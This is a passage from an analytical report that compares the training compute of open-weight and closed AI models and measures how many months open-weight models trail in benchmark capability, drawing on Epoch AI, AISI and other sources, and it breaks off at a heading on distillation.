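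Several other developers have built models similar in size to DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 29 October 2026, the French company Mistral released a model, probably Mistral Large 4, under an open-weight licence. It has a trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active. Tencent's Hy4, Meituan's 1.6-trillion-parameter model and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro have between 42 and 49 billion active parameters, about as many as Meta's Muse Spark Open.

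These models would all reach 10^25 FLOP at between 32 and 40 trillion tokens. If their developers used as much text as DeepSeek, each model's pre-training took between 8.3 × 10^24 and 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. Several of the year's leading open-weight models could therefore be just above or just below the EU's threshold, and only their developers would know which.

None of these models could plausibly match the 405B model's training compute, whatever their token counts. To do so, the Mistral model would need about 120 trillion tokens and the Xiaomi model about 150 trillion.

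Other models have fewer active parameters, which keeps their training compute well under 10^25 FLOP. Z.ai's GLM model of August 2026 has 18 billion active parameters and would need more than 90 trillion training tokens to reach that level. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with 12 billion, would need about 140 trillion. Alibaba's dense Qwen3.8-27B would need about 62 trillion.

OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took about 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, which is enough to calculate an upper limit on its training compute without a token count. If every chip had run at its theoretical peak in the common 16-bit format, the total would have been 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Real runs achieve 20 to 60 per cent of peak, which puts the total between 1.5 × 10^24 and 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

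Some new designs also make the active parameter count a less reliable guide to compute. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which Raschka dates to 23 November 2026 with no licence yet announced, has 78 layers but sends each token through 28 of them twice, for 106 layer passes in all. Repeating layers adds computation but no parameters, so a formula that counts each active parameter once would miss roughly a quarter of the computation. Inkling 2 Mini, a small model whose middle layers run three times, uses 3.4 billion different parameters per token but takes as much computation as an ordinary model with 5.4 billion active parameters.

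Lookup tables add to a model's size but require almost no compute. Meituan's model stores about 135 billion parameters in tables indexed by short sequences of tokens, and it reads entries from them without multiplying by the whole table.

### Most parameters and most compute

Moonshot described K3 at its launch as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) also claims that Kimi models were the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. An outside paper, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), ranks K3 as the largest open-weight release as of the paper's revision. DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Meituan model come next, at 1.6 trillion parameters each, followed by Kimi K2 and the Mistral and Xiaomi models at about a trillion.

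Llama 3.1 405B would rank well down that list, but it leads in compute because it is a dense model. K3 has seven times as many total parameters but only a quarter as many active ones. Kimi K2 has even fewer active parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion out of a trillion, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. That comes to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirteenth of the 405B's total. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B has a fourteenth of K2's parameters but took more than two and a half times as much compute to train.

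The K2-Horizon models provide an unusually clean test of how much training compute a mixture-of-experts design saves. The Institute of Foundation Models trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion, of which about 4.7 billion are active, on the same 22 trillion tokens. By the formula, the dense model took 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the mixture-of-experts model 6.2 × 10^23, or one-seventh as much. The institute reports that the mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. The two also differ in how they handle attention, so the mixture-of-experts design may not account for the whole result.

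Savings like that help explain why open developers have built ever larger models since 2024 without clearly exceeding the 405B's training compute. The total number of parameters still matters for running them. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 accelerators, specialised chips for AI calculations, which puts the model beyond the reach of most people who can legally download it.

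### Fully open models

Developers who also publish their data and training code work at a smaller scale. K2-Horizon is among the largest such efforts. The institute that developed it has released the weights, intermediate versions, training data, logs and code for six models, almost all under a standard open-source licence.

Its flagship has 375 billion parameters, of which 23.6 billion are active. The institute trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens and then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen text, in an intermediate phase that it calls mid-training:

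6 × (2.36 × 10^10) × (1.70 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This leaves out the output layer, which turns the model's final numbers into a probability for each possible token. With a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, the layer has 1.5 billion parameters, and including it would add about 6 per cent. Even so, the flagship took a sixteenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The dense 32-billion-parameter model in the same family is less than a tenth of the flagship's size but took more compute to train, at 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a ninth of the 405B's total and less than half of 10^25. OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or one-thirtieth of the 405B's total.

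Counting more of the work on K2-Horizon would not change its rank much. The institute used about 330 billion tokens of example answers to post-train the flagship, which adds 2 per cent. The token counts leave out reinforcement learning, which took 4.7 days according to the institute's logs. Other models also generated roughly 10 trillion of the tokens in the family's pre-training data. If a model with 30 billion active parameters had generated them all, the forward passes would have taken about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the flagship's own training compute.

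A newer model from Marin, a project that develops its models in public, is larger by parameters but not necessarily by compute. Raschka lists the base model, dated 17 November 2026, at 535 billion parameters, with 22.8 billion active. Marin would have had to train it on about 73 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

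## How much compute do closed frontier models use?

The largest closed training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. No comparable estimate seems to exist for the leading closed models of 2026. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts, so most estimates start from the training hardware or from benchmark scores.

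### Estimating from chips and training time

An analyst who knows how many chips a developer used, and for how long, can calculate the most operations that the chips could have performed. Real runs fall short of that maximum because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run actually achieves, so the estimate is:

compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

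Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of AI models, gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that training one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is a day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used that format and reached 30 per cent of peak speed:

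2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, and assuming 50 per cent would raise the total to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. The assumed number format can matter even more. The medical model MedBERT took a week to train on one V100 GPU, but its developers didn't report the number format, and the choice of format could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

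With closed frontier models, analysts often have to guess the number of chips and the training time as well. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports of both. Sometimes a developer mentions only a cost, which analysts can divide by the hourly rental price of a chip to get chip-hours. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of the range is about nine times the bottom, and the stated cost is too vague to support a much narrower estimate.

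### Estimating from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's training compute when even the hardware is unknown. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. Its estimate is the median across the available benchmarks.

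To allow for improvements in training methods, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute. It removed one model at a time from the data, refitted the curves and estimated that model's compute. It also ran the test with all three Llama 3 models removed together.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate divided by true figure |
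|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (family left out) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

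The mean error in estimated compute was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate were off by up to a factor of five, the true figure could be anywhere between 7.6 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

Five of the seven estimates were too high. The sample is small, but a plausible explanation is that the method can't distinguish a model trained with more compute from one with better data or a better design, so it overestimates the compute used by unusually efficient models. DeepSeek-V2 may be an example. The method can also underestimate the compute used by very strong models, because near the top of an S-shaped curve, a large increase in compute barely changes the score.

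Epoch AI did not apply the benchmark method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because they use extra computation to work through a problem before answering, so a high score might reflect the time spent on the answer more than the size of the training run. Epoch also left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it was newer than the others, and progress in training methods would have made the estimate too high. Both problems apply to the leading models of 2026, so the method is now of little use for the models about which the least is known.

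### The estimates for closed models

The table gives the main estimates, and its last column shows each as a multiple of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute. Epoch AI published the Grok 4 figure separately from the list that supplies the others, and didn't give it one of that list's labels.

| Model | Date | Estimate (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label | Basis | Ratio to the 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Hardware and training time | 0.6 |
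| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models | 3.9 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements | 12 |
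| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | — | Grok-3's resources and xAI's statements | 13 |

Epoch AI's main database uses similar labels. Epoch AI says a "confident" figure is accurate within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within about 30. These labels probably correspond to the three in the table, though the match isn't perfect. The list labels GPT-4's figure low-precision, while Epoch AI elsewhere uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate.

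Some of the labels also imply wider ranges than the reasoning behind them. A factor of about 30 in either direction would put Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^24 and nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI narrows this to between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. It reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and that Opus 4 is larger and could have used about as much compute as GPT-4.5 or Grok-3. This reasoning is sensible, but it includes no direct information about how Anthropic trained Opus 4.

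The benchmark-based estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is probably too low. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an analysis of the returns to larger training runs, the model used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Combined with Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the benchmark-based estimate. A rough cost-based estimate falls between the two. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, which would buy 100 million H100-hours at $2 per hour. At 40 per cent utilisation, that would be about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

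Grok 4 is at the top of the range. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for 102 days, and cost $490 million. Epoch AI based the estimate on what was known about Grok-3's training and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. It warns that the estimate is significantly uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague.

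The two published numbers for Grok 4, 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10^26 operations, are also only roughly consistent. In the common 16-bit format, 246 million H100-hours at full speed would yield about 8.8 × 10^26 operations. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would require 57 per cent utilisation, which is above the typical range of 30 to 50 per cent. That range would give a total of 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26. Training partly in a faster 8-bit format could explain the difference.

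Reinforcement learning makes the high figure harder to reach. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok-3. Reinforcement learning has lower utilisation than pre-training because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. If xAI spent half of the chip-hours on pre-training at 40 per cent utilisation and half on reinforcement learning at 10 per cent, Grok 4's total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half of the published figure. The even split is a guess.

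### How far apart are the largest open and closed runs?

Dividing Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 by the 405B's 3.8 × 10^25 gives a ratio of about 13. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Grok 4, because Meta published its own compute figure. Using the more detailed calculation for the 405B, which includes attention, lowers the ratio only to 12. Other assumptions about Grok 4 change it much more:

- If the Grok 4 figure is wrong by up to a factor of 3, the ratio is between 4 and 39.
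- If it is wrong by up to a factor of 10, the ratio is between 1.3 and 130.
- If Epoch AI's chip-hours are right and utilisation was 30 to 50 per cent, the ratio is between 7 and 12.
- If half of those chip-hours went to reinforcement learning, as in the example above, the ratio is about 6.

A reasonable reading of this evidence is that the largest closed training run used between 5 and 15 times as much compute as the largest open-weight run. The open-weight run is very unlikely to have matched the closed one.

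The ratio also depends heavily on xAI. Without it, the highest estimate in the table is for Claude Opus 4, at 3.9 times the 405B. Estimates for GPT-4.5 range from 1.7 to 5.5 times the 405B. xAI may also have gained less capability from its compute than its competitors did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether laboratories with less compute can compete, describes Grok 3 and 4 as probably inefficient for their size. The factor of 13 compares the largest runs on each side, and a typical leading closed model of 2025 was probably closer to the 405B.

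The 405B is unusual among open-weight models, though, and is more than two years old. DeepSeek V4 Pro, trained with roughly 1.0 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, is more typical of the large open-weight releases of 2026. Grok 4 used 40 to 50 times as much training compute.

The difference can also be measured by how long an open-weight run took to match a closed one. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and 16 months later Meta released the 405B, the first open-weight model with a clearly higher compute estimate than GPT-4's. But Google had announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Three years later, in late 2026, no open-weight model had clearly reached that amount. The Gemini estimate is low-precision, so the 405B may have matched it, but open developers have certainly not kept up with the growth in the largest closed runs. Epoch AI also finds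 that the gap in training compute between open and frontier models has grown. Open-weight models trail by much less time in measured capability than in compute.

### The missing figures for 2026

These comparisons all use closed models from 2025 or earlier. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. By November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index, according to its *Our latest work*, but neither seems to have a published compute estimate. Researchers can calculate DeepSeek V4 Pro's compute to within a few tens of per cent, but without estimates for the closed models it competes with, they don't know whether those models used 10 or 100 times as much.

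A rough calculation shows how large a training run a closed developer could have carried out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had computing capacity equal to fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. Suppose that one company had a third of this capacity and used a quarter of its share for a single run. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would perform about 10^27 operations in 90 days, 27 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B required.

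Extrapolating the historical trend gives a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the compute used in the largest runs had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, or 130 times the 405B's total.

Neither number is an estimate for an actual model, and there is good reason to doubt the second, because the fivefold trend describes the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the best. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4.

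### What the final run leaves out

GPT-5 is the clearest example of a better model from a smaller run. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. Each earlier generation of GPT had taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

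OpenAI could use less compute because new methods of training models to reason had made post-training much more productive. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with the new methods, they could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now match that performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI says the tenfold figure is a rough estimate based on limited data, and that the saving varies between benchmarks.

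This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model. Epoch AI says OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the spare compute for experiments. Reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more compute at every step, and developers have to test what works before they commit to a long run. Anthropic's models were meanwhile beating OpenAI's at coding, so a delay would have hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Transformer reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as "a big disaster".

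Although the final training run shrank, OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. It also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released models under that name, but outsiders can't check the prediction without a compute estimate.

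Denain and Wu studied how AI developers split their research budgets between final runs, which produce the released models, and experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The study became possible in January 2026, when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) went public and had to disclose their compute spending. Denain and Wu estimated what the companies' final runs would have cost from the compute used for each released model, a range of utilisation rates and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

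| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The last column, calculated from the previous two, shows why comparing final runs understates the difference between these companies. OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on total research compute. It spent 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs and 23 times as much in total.

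The exact multiples are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated final-run costs. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent, although Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they could not also remove the research spending on those models. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers computing services it bought but not research on its own hardware, so its true total was higher. The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP, and a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final runs because experiments leave chips idle more often.

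In theory, a company that follows the leaders needs fewer experiments because it can learn from their results. MiniMax's higher share of research compute spent on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Both Chinese companies still spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs, so whatever they learned from others did not remove the need for experiments.

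Total compute budgets also include the compute that companies use to serve customers. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models, compared with $180 million in total for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and $192 million for Z.ai in the first six. Scaling the Chinese companies' figures up to a full year gives a ratio of about 11. For research compute alone, the ratio is about 7, so part of the difference comes from Anthropic's larger customer base. Epoch AI considers the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they come from press reports of the company's projections.

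Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, about six times its 2025 total. MiniMax and Z.ai would have needed to increase their own spending about sixfold to maintain the same ratio to Anthropic's.

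## How far do open-weight models trail in capability, and why?

Most recent measurements put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. This capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of measured performance and an open-weight model matching it. It has stayed short even though the largest closed training runs have used roughly ten times as much compute as the largest open ones.

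In the table below, Epoch AI's general figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The figure for furniture assembly, a test of visual reasoning, comes from *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings. Epoch AI's result for cyber tasks, which test hacking skills, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's American counterpart.

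Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which advocates open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis.

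| Source | Test | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware (Mozilla) | Length of tasks completed | Best available, to September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |
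| Hindustan Times (Tveit Ihle) | Public benchmarks | Chinese models before June 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Hindustan Times (Tveit Ihle) | Private benchmarks | Chinese models before June 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Best available, September 2026 | 7 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | Models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
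| CAISI | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark, but the models it compared are long out of date.

### How the measurements work

For its 2026 figure, Epoch AI identified the open-weight model with the highest ECI score to date on each day from 1 January to 28 May. It then found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

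That rule is lenient. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag rises from four months to six. The gap in points doesn't depend on the rule. On an average day, the best open-weight model was 8 ECI points behind, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. This is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, although competitors made part of that gain sooner.

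The earlier analysis also treated statistically insignificant differences as ties, so Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. The average lag before rounding was 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.3, so the rise to four months in 2026 could easily be noise. The lag varied widely over the period. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was level with the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later.

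Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. By this method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. After release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026.

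AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

Both models did worse on a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the leading models for cyber tasks. GLM-5.2's lag on this test therefore fits AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, but V4 Pro's is longer. AISI gives the long tests less weight because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models,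 so it may have slightly underestimated them.

### Why the results disagree

The size of the lag can depend heavily on the benchmark. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 54.4 per cent on a test of turning flaws into working attacks, against 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified these scores. Cyber tasks don't always show a longer lag than other tasks, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than in general.

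Public benchmarks probably overstate how capable open-weight models are. When developers can see the questions, they can train a model on very similar ones, whether or not they mean to. Tveit Ihle found that the lag of Chinese models nearly doubled on private benchmarks, whose questions stay secret, and the Hindustan Times reports that an American government study in May 2026 found a similar gap. Epoch AI also warns that its index may understate the lag for this reason. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi treats an open-weight model's benchmark scores as a ceiling on how good it is. That is one blogger's judgment, but it is consistent with the results on private benchmarks.

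Closed developers also hold back finished models, so a lag measured from public release leaves out that time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of Mythos with safeguards for general use, 114 days after it finished training Mythos. Adding 114 days to a four-month lag would nearly double it, but the correction should be smaller because open developers also need time between training and release. Z.ai, for example, planned to spend about two weeks on security checks between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing it.

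The lag is longer for people with ordinary hardware. Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's comparison uses models running on hosted services. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier.

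### A check with old models

Comparing models across several years is difficult because a benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they get nearly every question right. Cloutier and colleagues therefore divided the period since 2022 into three eras and chose different benchmarks for each. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the software, hardware and settings people would have used when each open-weight model came out. For each era they scaled the best result to 100 and averaged the scores.

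In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B closed that gap for open-weight models in July 2024, with a score of 86. The second era began with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up with it after 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues treat Claude Opus 4.5 as the first reliable agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks with tools.

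Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. The evidence for this pattern is thin. There are only three eras, and in the third, GLM-5.2 needed 6 months to pass GPT-5.2, which had outscored Opus 4.5 on the same tests. The catch-up times also measure only how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. By the time GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 beats it on their tests.

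The re-run supports the general finding that the lag is a matter of months, but it also shows how much a single model's lag depends on the test. Raschka's 71-day lag for Llama 3.1 405B starts at GPT-4o's release, which implies that the 405B had matched GPT-4o. In the SemiAnalysis tests, no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release. The ECI put the 405B level with a closed model even newer than GPT-4o.

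It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's results suggest it is, and Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's general measurements show no narrowing, so it seems more reasonable to doubt the fitted rates than to expect open models to overtake closed ones that soon.

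### Why less compute does not mean a longer lag

The lag is measured against an older closed model, so the developer of an open-weight model can use what the field has learned since. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the ECI with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 11 times as much. Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 compute figure speculative, so the real ratio could be very different.

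General progress in training methods seems too slow to explain this. Moonshot AI claims a 2.5-fold efficiency gain for Kimi K3, but only over Kimi K2, its own model from a year earlier. Even if every developer's efficiency improved that much each year, one with a tenth of the leader's compute would need two and a half years to reach the leader's current level. Reaching it in four months would require efficiency to improve a thousandfold each year.

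The relevant compute gap may be less than tenfold, because the best closed models are often not the ones that took the most compute, as GPT-5 showed. The true capability lag is also probably longer than four months. These two factors partly explain why the lag looks so small relative to the compute gap, and the rest of the explanation must be how open developers use their compute.

**Copying published advances.** Open developers can skip much of the trial and error once someone else has shown that a method works. Epoch AI points out that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with about half the compute.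 Their system scored 80 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, and the original scored 90.

However, copying also helps the leaders, who can read DeepSeek's papers and hire its researchers. If both sides adopt a method that halves the compute they need, a tenfold gap between them does not shrink. Copying takes time, too. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long a new training run might take. That would be most of a four-month lag, and the experiments needed to make the method work would take additional time.

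The K2-Horizon models showed that a sparse, mixture-of-experts design can cut training compute to about a seventh with little loss of performance. This helps explain how DeepSeek V3 scored 132 on the ECI in December 2024 with one-eleventh of the compute used for the dense Llama 3.1 405B, which had scored 128 five months earlier. Sparse designs are less helpful in explaining why open-weight models are close to closed ones, because closed developers can use them too.

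Epoch AI found that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models were trained on 20 times as much data per parameter as the 2022 Chinchilla study recommended.

This trend does not reduce training compute. The Chinchilla ratio is meant to give the best model for a fixed amount of compute, so moving away from it should make the model somewhat worse. The Chinchilla study examined dense models, though, and the best ratio may be higher for mixture-of-experts models. By the 6ND formula, raising the ratio 20-fold for the same training compute gives a model about 4.5 times smaller, trained on about 4.5 times as much text. The smaller model takes less compute to run, which also reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

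**Reinforcement learning.** A modest amount of extra training can add substantial capability. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek V3 scores 133 and the May 2025 version of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, scores 142. R1's total training compute was only about 20 per cent higher than V3's. This 9-point gain is larger than the average gap between open and closed models in 2026, although some of the gain comes from R1 reasoning at length before answering.

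Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, keeping the base model of GLM-5.2 and training it further on longer and more varied tasks, according to CNA. A company can therefore make large gains without paying for another pre-training run. This advantage for companies with little compute may shrink, because leaders such as xAI have also started to spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

### How much does distillation explain?

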